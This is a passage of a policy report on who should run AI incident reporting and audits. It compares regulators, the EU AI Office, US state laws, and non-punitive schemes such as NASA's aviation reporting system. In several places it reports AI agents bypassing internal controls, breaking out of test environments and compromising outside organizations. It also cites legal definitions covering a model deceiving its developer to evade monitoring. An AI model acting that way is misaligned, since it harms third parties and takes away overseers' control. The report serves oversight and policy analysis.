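# Who should run AI incident reporting and audits, and how their incentives affect reliability

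## What reporting and audit schemes do, and who runs them now

AI incident reporting means notifying a responsible body when an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. AI auditing means checking a developer's systems, procedures or claims against a stated standard, with access to non-public information. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have been subject to incident reporting and audits for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. The first American law requiring them to report incidents dates from September 2025.

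In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The company notified the European Union's AI Office, published a report and let outsiders investigate. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation.

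Current proposals differ on who should hear of such an event first, establish what happened, and check that the repair holds. They would give the work to regulators, public bodies that cannot punish anyone, auditors paid by developers, insurers and industry associations, or nonprofits that refuse developers' money. Each would gain or lose something different by finding a problem.

### Incidents, near misses, audits and evaluations

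"Incident" has no agreed meaning in AI policy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which draws on nine safety-critical American industries, uses the word for any event that caused harm (a harm event) or could have but did not (a near miss). It distinguishes incidents from "issues", the conditions that make an incident possible. For example, a security gap in a test environment is an issue. If an AI agent gets out through the gap, that is a near miss if it does no harm and a harm event if it breaks into another company's servers.

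Other definitions are narrower. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, count an event as an incident only if it has consequences such as injury, property loss or an infringement of rights. This excludes near misses, which make up most of the available evidence in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, and a scheme that collects only harmful events would provide little evidence either way.

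People use the terms for checking AI systems even more loosely, sometimes treating "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as synonyms and sometimes as names for quite different activities. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance by scoring its answers to a fixed set of questions. An audit compares something with a standard. It may draw on evaluations, but it may also check whether staff followed the company's own safety procedures, which testing the model would not show. Miranda Bogen, who founded a governance lab at a civil society organization, warns that legislators who leave these terms vague may get box-ticking exercises that give false confidence.

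Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* proposes sorting assessments by scope and independence. Scope ranges from open-ended exploration to measuring one precise fact. New York City's Local Law 144 is near the precise end because it requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific bias metric. This makes companies comparable but is poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. The least independent assessors are the team that built the system. Contracted outsiders are more independent but may face limits on what they can publish. The most independent are outsiders with no contract with the developer, who can speak freely but often lack the access needed to check anything important.

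A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor one of its customers or suppliers, but the developer can still pay the auditor. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to hire third-party auditors and allows this arrangement.

### The jobs an operator can hold

Arguments over who should "run" a scheme often go wrong because the word covers several jobs. An operator, meaning any body that runs part of a scheme, can do one or more of the following:

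- Receive reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes in reports of environmental damage, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then routes them to the agencies concerned.
- Investigate, which means establishing what happened and why. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for American transport accidents, with no regulatory authority.
- Audit, usually on a schedule and whether or not anything has gone wrong.
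- License auditors: decide who is competent to audit, and remove those who do it badly.
- Punish, through fines, recalls or lawsuits.
- Publish, so that other companies and the public can learn from the findings.

One body may do several of these jobs, and a law may assign some of them to no one. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, must review every one that a developer files, and publishes an annual summary. Only the Attorney General can seek fines. The act does not empower the Office to inspect the developer, demand its records or order a repair, so any real investigation is left to the company unless another authority steps in.

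The choice of operator matters because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, depends on another, the agent (a term unrelated to AI agents here), to act on its behalf. The agent has its own interests, and the principal cannot see enough of the work to judge its quality. With AI, the public is the principal and the operator is the agent. The public cannot read a developer's logs or test an unreleased model, so it relies on the operator to do so. If the operator reports no problems, the public cannot tell whether it searched hard and found none or barely searched.

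Even without corruption, an operator's interests can bias its work. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid soliciting incident reports if they expect the reports to reflect badly on them, because a long list of accidents looks like a failure of oversight. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The operator also depends for most of its information on the developer, whose own interests can distort what it reports, so even an honest operator can pass on a misleading account that it had no means of checking.

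### Learning and accountability

Reporting schemes have two aims, learning and accountability. Learning means using past events to prevent future ones, at the company concerned and at its competitors. Accountability means making those responsible correct the fault or pay for it. Legislators tend to want both, but Wei and Heim find that systems which serve both are rare in practice, because the two aims usually require opposite designs.

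Reporters more readily trust an agency that has no enforcement powers, but without those powers the agency can do little to hold anyone to account. Fear of reprisal is a main reason individuals stay silent, so a scheme built for learning may need to hide their names. However, anonymous reports can be less reliable, and investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, because legislators can define a death or a serious injury fairly clearly, but much of the useful learning comes from near misses that a company could easily conceal. If a voluntary scheme sends reports of near misses straight to an agency that can fine the reporter, few reporters will come forward.

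This supports separate channels, and Wei and Heim reach roughly that conclusion, saying that pursuing both aims could require several systems with one aim each. It isn't a reason to reject mandatory reporting. They cite Kesari's 2023 finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states made companies report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general, perhaps because the prospect of reporting deterred unsafe practices. Their own evidence is limited because they deliberately chose examples from American industries with well-established schemes. The rarity of dual-purpose systems also doesn't prove that one could never work for AI, though it suggests that anyone designing one should plan how to avoid deterring reports.

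So far, the law has mostly combined monitoring with accountability. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a single reporting duty several objectives, including an early warning system for authorities and clear accountability for providers. SB 53's opening findings similarly include both monitoring the effects of AI after release and advancing accountability, and the official who sues for fines can also see the reports used for the law's annual summary.

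Wei and Heim describe any reporting system along seven dimensions, the first of which is its policy goal. The table lists their options beside the choices in California's law.

| Dimension | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Some of each |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, outside parties, companies, employees, governments | Developers and members of the public submit; the Office of Emergency Services receives |
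| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has materialized | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Harm events, plus one kind of near miss |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential: reports are exempt from public records requests |
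| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible sharing with other authorities, an anonymized annual summary |

### Who receives reports today

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. Three American states have since adopted their own. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

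| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What triggers the duty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Critical safety incident | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Critical safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |
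| Illinois SB 315 | Both the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the Attorney General | 72 hours from having reason to believe that an incident occurred | Critical safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | Without undue delay | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
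| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Recalls and similar measures; member states set fines | Probably little effect before December 2027 |

All three state laws cover frontier developers, defined as those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and give them 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They differ mainly in who receives the reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act before it could take effect, places the receiving office under the state's financial regulator and requires that office to consider passing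 reports to the Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sends every report directly to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, who can sue the developers. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 2028, but the act's reporting section has no such delay.

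The threshold is high in all three states. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds.
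- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident that harms no one can be reportable only if it involves deception of the developer. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, so the best-known AI incidents of 2026 may have created no duty to report to any state.

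Experience elsewhere suggests that companies will use gaps in such definitions to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key, and states that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. Deciding whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires much more judgement than deciding whether data was encrypted, and the developer makes that judgement first.

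The penalties also have gaps. All frontier developers must report, but the states can fine only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold and far less for the leading developers. The states can also fine a large developer for breaching its own published safety framework. An honest report of a serious loss of control might document such a breach, and none of the three acts contains a safe harbour, a promise that the state will not use a report made in good faith against the company that filed it. The states have combined learning and accountability in the way that Wei and Heim's study would caution against, and the fines may be too small to achieve much accountability.

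The EU has two reporting channels. In one, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission can fine them under Article 101. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under Article 55. Fischer and Presta point out that the act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and that arguably none of these occurred. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count.

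Article 73 covers high-risk systems, including AI used in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure. Reports go to national market surveillance authorities or the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, a compliance reference, lists the deadlines. A provider may file an incomplete report and add to it later. It must then investigate the incident, and under the Commission's draft guidance it may not change the system in ways that could affect later analysis without informing the authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins says authorities may order measures, including recalls, within seven days of receiving a report. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably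 has little to apply to until then.

Outside these laws, coverage is limited. The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour, though older rules happen to cover some cases. Merken and Scarcella give the example of public companies, which must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no data breach or loss to investors. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

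Volunteers fill part of the gap through the AI Incident Database and two similar projects, which accept submissions from anyone, filter them and publish the results, but can't compel anyone to report. Wei and Heim consider these projects a good first step, but find that they often lack the detail needed to learn from incidents and that neither industry nor government has fully committed to them. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

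Of the state bodies that receive incident reports, New York's office comes closest to being an AI regulator. California and Illinois gave the work to emergency agencies, but New York created a dedicated office and charges large developers proportionate shares of its costs. The office can write rules and consider requiring more information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. Even in New York, though, the Attorney General must go to court to obtain a fine for an unreported incident.

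## The case for a government regulator

Supporters of a government regulator argue that a developer can refuse requests from anyone else. Private auditors see only what their contracts allow, and nonprofits see only what the company agrees to show them. A regulator can demand a developer's logs, fine the company for withholding them, and order it to fix or withdraw a model. Legislators can also give the regulator the right to enter premises. The regulator does not depend on the developer for future business, and it answers to politicians whom voters can remove.

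A second argument is economic. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Public vs Private Bodies* that developers of advanced AI risk imposing severe costs, which economists call externalities, on people who never agreed to bear them. A company that does not pay for a harm has too little reason to prevent it, which is a standard justification for government intervention.

Supporters of a regulator can cite several cases from 2026 in which companies disclosed incidents on their own terms. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized for waiting until its internal investigation had finished. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies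 during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. After the Hugging Face breach, Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

A legal deadline, a named recipient and a penalty for not reporting would deal with most of these problems. But an emergency office like California's could receive the reports without otherwise acting as a regulator. Supporters of a regulator must therefore also argue that companies behave better when they have to report to a body that can punish them.

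### Does reporting to an enforcer change conduct?

The main evidence comes from American data breach laws. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty states began requiring companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. Some also required companies to tell the attorney general or a similar regulator, and others added different provisions at different times. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) used this variation to estimate the effect of each provision.

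Kesari took the number of identity theft reports per 100,000 residents, for each state and year since 2000, from a complaints database kept by the Federal Trade Commission. The difficulty is knowing what the number would have been without the law. Kesari used a method called synthetic control, which builds an artificial twin for each state that adopted a provision. The twin is a weighted average of states that had not adopted it, with weights chosen so that its report rate tracks the real state's rate in the years before the law. Data on age, race, education, internet access and credit card use help to improve the match. The estimated effect in a given year is then:

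effect = (rate in the real state) − (weighted average of rates in the comparison states)

Averaging over the adopting states and the years after adoption gives these results:

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must notify affected consumers (the baseline law) | −4.50 | −5.55% |
| Must also notify a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% |
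| Must also notify credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% |
| Must notify within a fixed time | −7.88 | −9.32% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.66 | −3.40% |
| Must disclose when encrypted data is lost with its key | −15.65 | −11.46% |
| Must disclose even when the company judges the risk of harm low | +5.15 | +4.91% |

The figure for regulators is slightly below the 10.1% that Wei and Heim quote, but it is among the largest in the table. Kesari notes that an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, using a different statistical method, also found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators.

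The result for credit reporting agencies makes it harder to attribute the drop in reports to the threat of punishment. These agencies cannot fine a company, yet requiring companies to notify them was associated with almost the same drop. Kesari's method cannot separate the possible causes. Companies may have improved their security to avoid an investigation, or attorneys general may have been better at reaching consumers, who could then freeze their credit. Kesari leans towards the second explanation for the results as a whole, and classes notifying a regulator among the provisions that help consumers protect themselves.

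However, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no fall in misuse of the stolen data over the longer term. Kesari attributes the disagreement mainly to different methods and outcome measures, and to the weak effect of baseline laws. That may be right, but Greenwood and Vaaler report that their result held across different types of law. Kesari also counts only identity theft that victims reported. In addition, companies operating nationally may have changed their practices everywhere once a few states had acted, which would obscure the laws' effect in any comparison between states.

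The studies give some support to making companies report to a capable outside body, but much less to the claim that this body must be able to punish them. The last row of the table also suggests caution about requiring companies to disclose everything. Kesari's tentative explanation is that companies must investigate a breach before they can skip disclosing it as low-risk, and that being ready to investigate improves their security.

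### The EU AI Office's first test

The best current test of an AI regulator is in Brussels. On August 2, 2026 the EU's AI Office gained three powers over the developers of general-purpose models, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence of escalating steps:

- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information. A developer that refuses or misleads it faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
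- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. The same fine applies to a developer that denies access.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Office would examine a model through remote access. Christoph's list does not include entering a developer's premises, so the Office's powers would be narrower than those of a regulator that can enter a factory.

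OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had a similar case, in which a Claude model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organizations.

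This was not formally an investigation as of December 6, 2026, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta called it one. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and reports that it was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Office has so far used only the first and mildest of its powers, and has announced no finding, order or fine.

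It may struggle to go further, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act extends that far. Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had any duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

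A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). The Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by stating in its official reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. A company can still expect a full report to prompt further questions.

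The Office has shown that it can ask a company for more information than the company chose to give, but nobody outside the Commission and the two companies yet knows whether the answers were any better.

### How much of the work government should do

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving government a much larger role. "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the main bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These two proposals and a third, the FRONTIER Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block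 dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

A regulator usually has to find out about a problem before it can act, but when approval is required, the developer has to come forward before it can sell its product. Approval before release would still come too late for some of the incidents that prompted these bills. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was unreleased and that OpenAI was evaluating it internally at the time. Evaluators working inside the company would have had a better chance of seeing what happened. They would also cost more, need access to some of the company's most closely guarded secrets, and not arrive soon, since most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

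"Trust but verify" is a middle course first outlined in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out how to apply it. Because developers hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues treat California's SB 53 as the leading example and hope it will produce the evidence that later laws need.

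So far California relies more on trust than on verification, because the office that receives incident reports has no power to inspect developers. Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism and say the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Stein and colleagues offer a way to decide which checks government should carry out itself. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, where checking a company's claims was costly, and where auditors had to handle sensitive information. Private auditors did more where speed and cost mattered more and there were many companies to check.

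For AI, Stein and colleagues divide the work by how much access to the model the auditor needs. A black-box evaluation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. A white-box evaluation gives the auditor full access to the model's internal workings, and a grey-box evaluation gives partial access. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially grey-box and white-box ones, because a leak from these could do great damage and a lenient result could endanger the public. They would leave black-box evaluations and audits of a company's governance and security to private auditors under public oversight.

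This is a sensible division, but the case studies cannot prove that it works. Stein and colleagues say they describe how industries arrange their audits and do not measure how effective the audits are. They assume a regime performs well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks. If aviation and nuclear power adopted public auditors for historical or political reasons, the comparison would be less useful to AI policymakers.

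### Expertise, pay, speed and political control

The usual objection to a regulator is that it won't understand what it regulates. The Next Web reported that when the AI Office's powers took effect, its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. Agence Europe counts 40 of the Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of people for auditing alone. The Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

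Defenders reply that a regulator can borrow expertise and use the law to get access. On access, Virkkunen said that requests would become mandatory in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who support enforcement, and an Oxford professor who is lead scientific adviser. According to the Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October on incidents in which developers lost control of models. These experts can help judge evidence, but they are less help with the slow work of reading logs and rerunning tests, because most of the panel's members have full-time university jobs.

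Pay makes it harder to hire those people permanently, since AI companies want them too. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, for example, has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI. Governments can respond by charging the industry for its own supervision, as New York plans to do. A poorly funded regulator may also be better than none. Kesari cites a $5 million budget for the California Attorney General's consumer protection work, which supported 23 attorneys, and argues that better-funded regulators might have achieved more than the breach study found.

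The Brussels case supports the criticism that government regulators are slow. More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still reading replies, and AI capabilities had advanced in the meantime. Christoph partly answers this criticism with the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says that platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality changed their approach once they saw the Commission asking questions. The AI Act also lets the Commission accept binding commitments from a developer, which can fix a problem without years of litigation. Stein and colleagues add that a public body's slowness matters less in an industry with only a few large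 companies to audit.

The objection about political control is harder to answer because that control is also one of the regulator's claimed strengths. A government that can block a model might threaten to do so to punish a company it dislikes, or might go easy on a national champion. Even a well-meaning government can change its mind. EU institutions agreed to scale back parts of the AI Act just as the AI Office was gaining its powers. Defenders reply that voters and legislators can at least see what a public body does and challenge it. In May 2026, for example, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission to complain that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

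The EU has also tried to keep its scientific advice separate from its politics. Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest. They can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model. The Commission still decides whether to impose a fine.

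## The case for a public body with no power to punish

Supporters of a regulator count the power to fine among its main advantages, but that power also gives people a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. A pilot who misreads a chart and recovers in time may be the only person who knows what went wrong. If the report goes to the agency that can suspend the pilot's licence, the pilot is safer saying nothing, and the next crew to use the chart gets no warning. Supporters of a public body without enforcement powers argue that people tell the truth about mistakes to someone who cannot punish them, and their best evidence comes from American aviation.

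### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Everyone on board died. According to NASA (2017), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other crews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also heard about the incident, but NASA notes that there was no accepted way to get such a warning to every airline quickly.

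The FAA set up its own reporting programme in spring 1975, on the recommendation of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA had repeatedly promised not to punish people who reported, but Aero Crew News' *NASA’s ASRS* explains that pilots saw reporting to the FAA as like confessing a crime to the police. Their union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports, and suggested NASA.

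The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began on April 15, 1976, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. NASA, which ran the system, knew aviation but had no authority over airlines or pilots. It also had its own reason to want the role, since the reports would help its research on human error, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper on the system, points out. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to offer incentives for reporting, and NASA designed it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

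Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 1997 paper. Wei and Heim put the total since the scheme began at more than two million. The switch from the FAA to NASA is one of the best natural experiments in this field. The industry and the regulator stayed the same, and the FAA had already promised leniency, but the number of reports went from none to thousands when they went to NASA instead. The comparison isn't clean, because NASA also redesigned the programme and the FAA's own version had only six months to win pilots over.

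The two million reports are evidence that people trust ASRS, and Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had picked up. But people choose whether to report, so the totals do not measure safety. They cannot show how common a mistake is or whether it is becoming rarer.

### What happens to a report

NASA handles the daily work of receiving reports, removing identifying details and analysing what is left. A report goes through five steps:

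1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes the event on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. If it describes an accident or a crime, the reporter loses confidentiality, and NASA passes the report to the authorities with the name attached.
3. The analysts may call the reporter to ask for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. It also removes company names and any dates or details that could identify someone.
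4. The reporter gets limited immunity. A federal rule, which Flying's *ASRS* identifies as FAR 91.25, stops the FAA from using the report to discipline the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation but waives the fine or suspension.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport. It also adds reports to a public database. It cannot order anyone to act on them.

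The waiver in the fourth step applies only if the pilot filed within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. It does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show the pilot is unqualified, and it excludes any pilot the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

These rules complicate the case for a body that cannot punish. Immunity is valuable to a pilot only because the FAA would otherwise impose a penalty, so much of the motive for using NASA's confidential reporting system comes from the FAA. The FAA's *NASA Reporting*, a guide for pilots, describes NASA as an "honest broker" between the two sides. Such a broker would have much less to offer in an industry with no regulator, or with one whose fines nobody feared.

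### Investigating without enforcing

The NTSB, rather than ASRS, investigates accidents. It determines their probable cause and recommends changes, which the FAA or the industry can reject.

Under its "party system", the board also lets the organizations under scrutiny, such as airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions, contribute specialists to the investigations it leads. Wei and Heim report that this outside participation, the board's lack of regulatory power and its insulation from politics have together made investigations more collaborative. Companies benefit from taking part because they get early access to information about the accident. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which reduces the legal risk of being candid.

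The obvious weakness is that a manufacturer may be helping to explain a crash for which it will later be sued. The board responds that its own staff lead the investigation and its own members decide the cause. It can also subpoena evidence from an uncooperative company. A body that cannot punish companies can therefore still be given the power to make them hand over evidence, which matters for AI because the developer holds most of it.

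By contrast, OpenAI voluntarily allowed the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and no public board was in charge. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, found that such voluntary investigations had produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

### The railway copy

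The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, tried to reproduce the success of ASRS with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Like ASRS, C3RS collected reports of near misses and was run by NASA as a neutral operator. But a 2022 count by Congress's audit office, cited by Wei and Heim, found only 23 of about 800 railway companies taking part. Some companies joined but later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

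The main difference between ASRS and C3RS is who decides to take part. A pilot can send a report to ASRS whatever the airline thinks of it. Railway workers can use C3RS only if their employer has joined and agreed not to discipline them for the close calls they report. The company gives up some control over its staff, while much of the benefit goes to other railways that learn from its mistakes. NASA's neutrality could reassure workers who feared the regulator, but it gave employers little reason to join.

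The figure counts companies, not workers, so it could understate coverage if the larger railways were more likely to join. It also doesn't separate companies that distrusted the scheme from those that gave it little thought. Even so, C3RS is strong evidence against the claim that a neutral operator is enough. The FAA's programme failed because pilots distrusted the recipient of their reports, and replacing the recipient solved the problem. The railway companies had other reasons to stay out, and having NASA in charge did not remove those reasons.

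### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would give NASA's role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and regulates no one. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub there, estimated to cost $10–25 million a year. Companies, researchers, employees and members of the public could report both harms and hazards that might cause them. Reporters could give their names to the hub's staff alone, and only government agencies would see sensitive details of AI systems. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports with other contributors would get fuller or earlier access to what others had reported.

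The argument for choosing NIST is that it is neutral and has experience with a national database of software vulnerabilities. Robusto adds in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* that NIST has good relations with industry, including a consortium of nearly 300 companies and other members working on AI safety. Those relations would probably make companies more willing to report, but they might also make NIST reluctant to publish findings that embarrass its partners.

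The hub would be weaker than ASRS in two important ways. It would not waive penalties for companies that report. Croxton and colleagues instead expect companies to report to gain public trust and favour with enforcement agencies. The hub's staff might also share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues say the government should take steps to minimize retribution, but they do not propose a legal bar like the FAA's.

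CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that voluntary reporting is enough. Its *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found that voluntary schemes in American health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET proposes combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public, including journalists and watchdogs. A central authority would set minimum requirements so that agencies collected comparable data. CSET would also create an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents and recommend changes, much as the NTSB does.

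Members of Congress from both parties have proposed an investigating body, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board shows why the new body's legal basis would matter. An executive order led to that board's creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a major Chinese hacking campaign. A board established by statute, with fixed terms for its members, would be harder to remove.

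GovAI's brief concentrates on what current laws fail to capture. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with competitors. GovAI recommends that governments:

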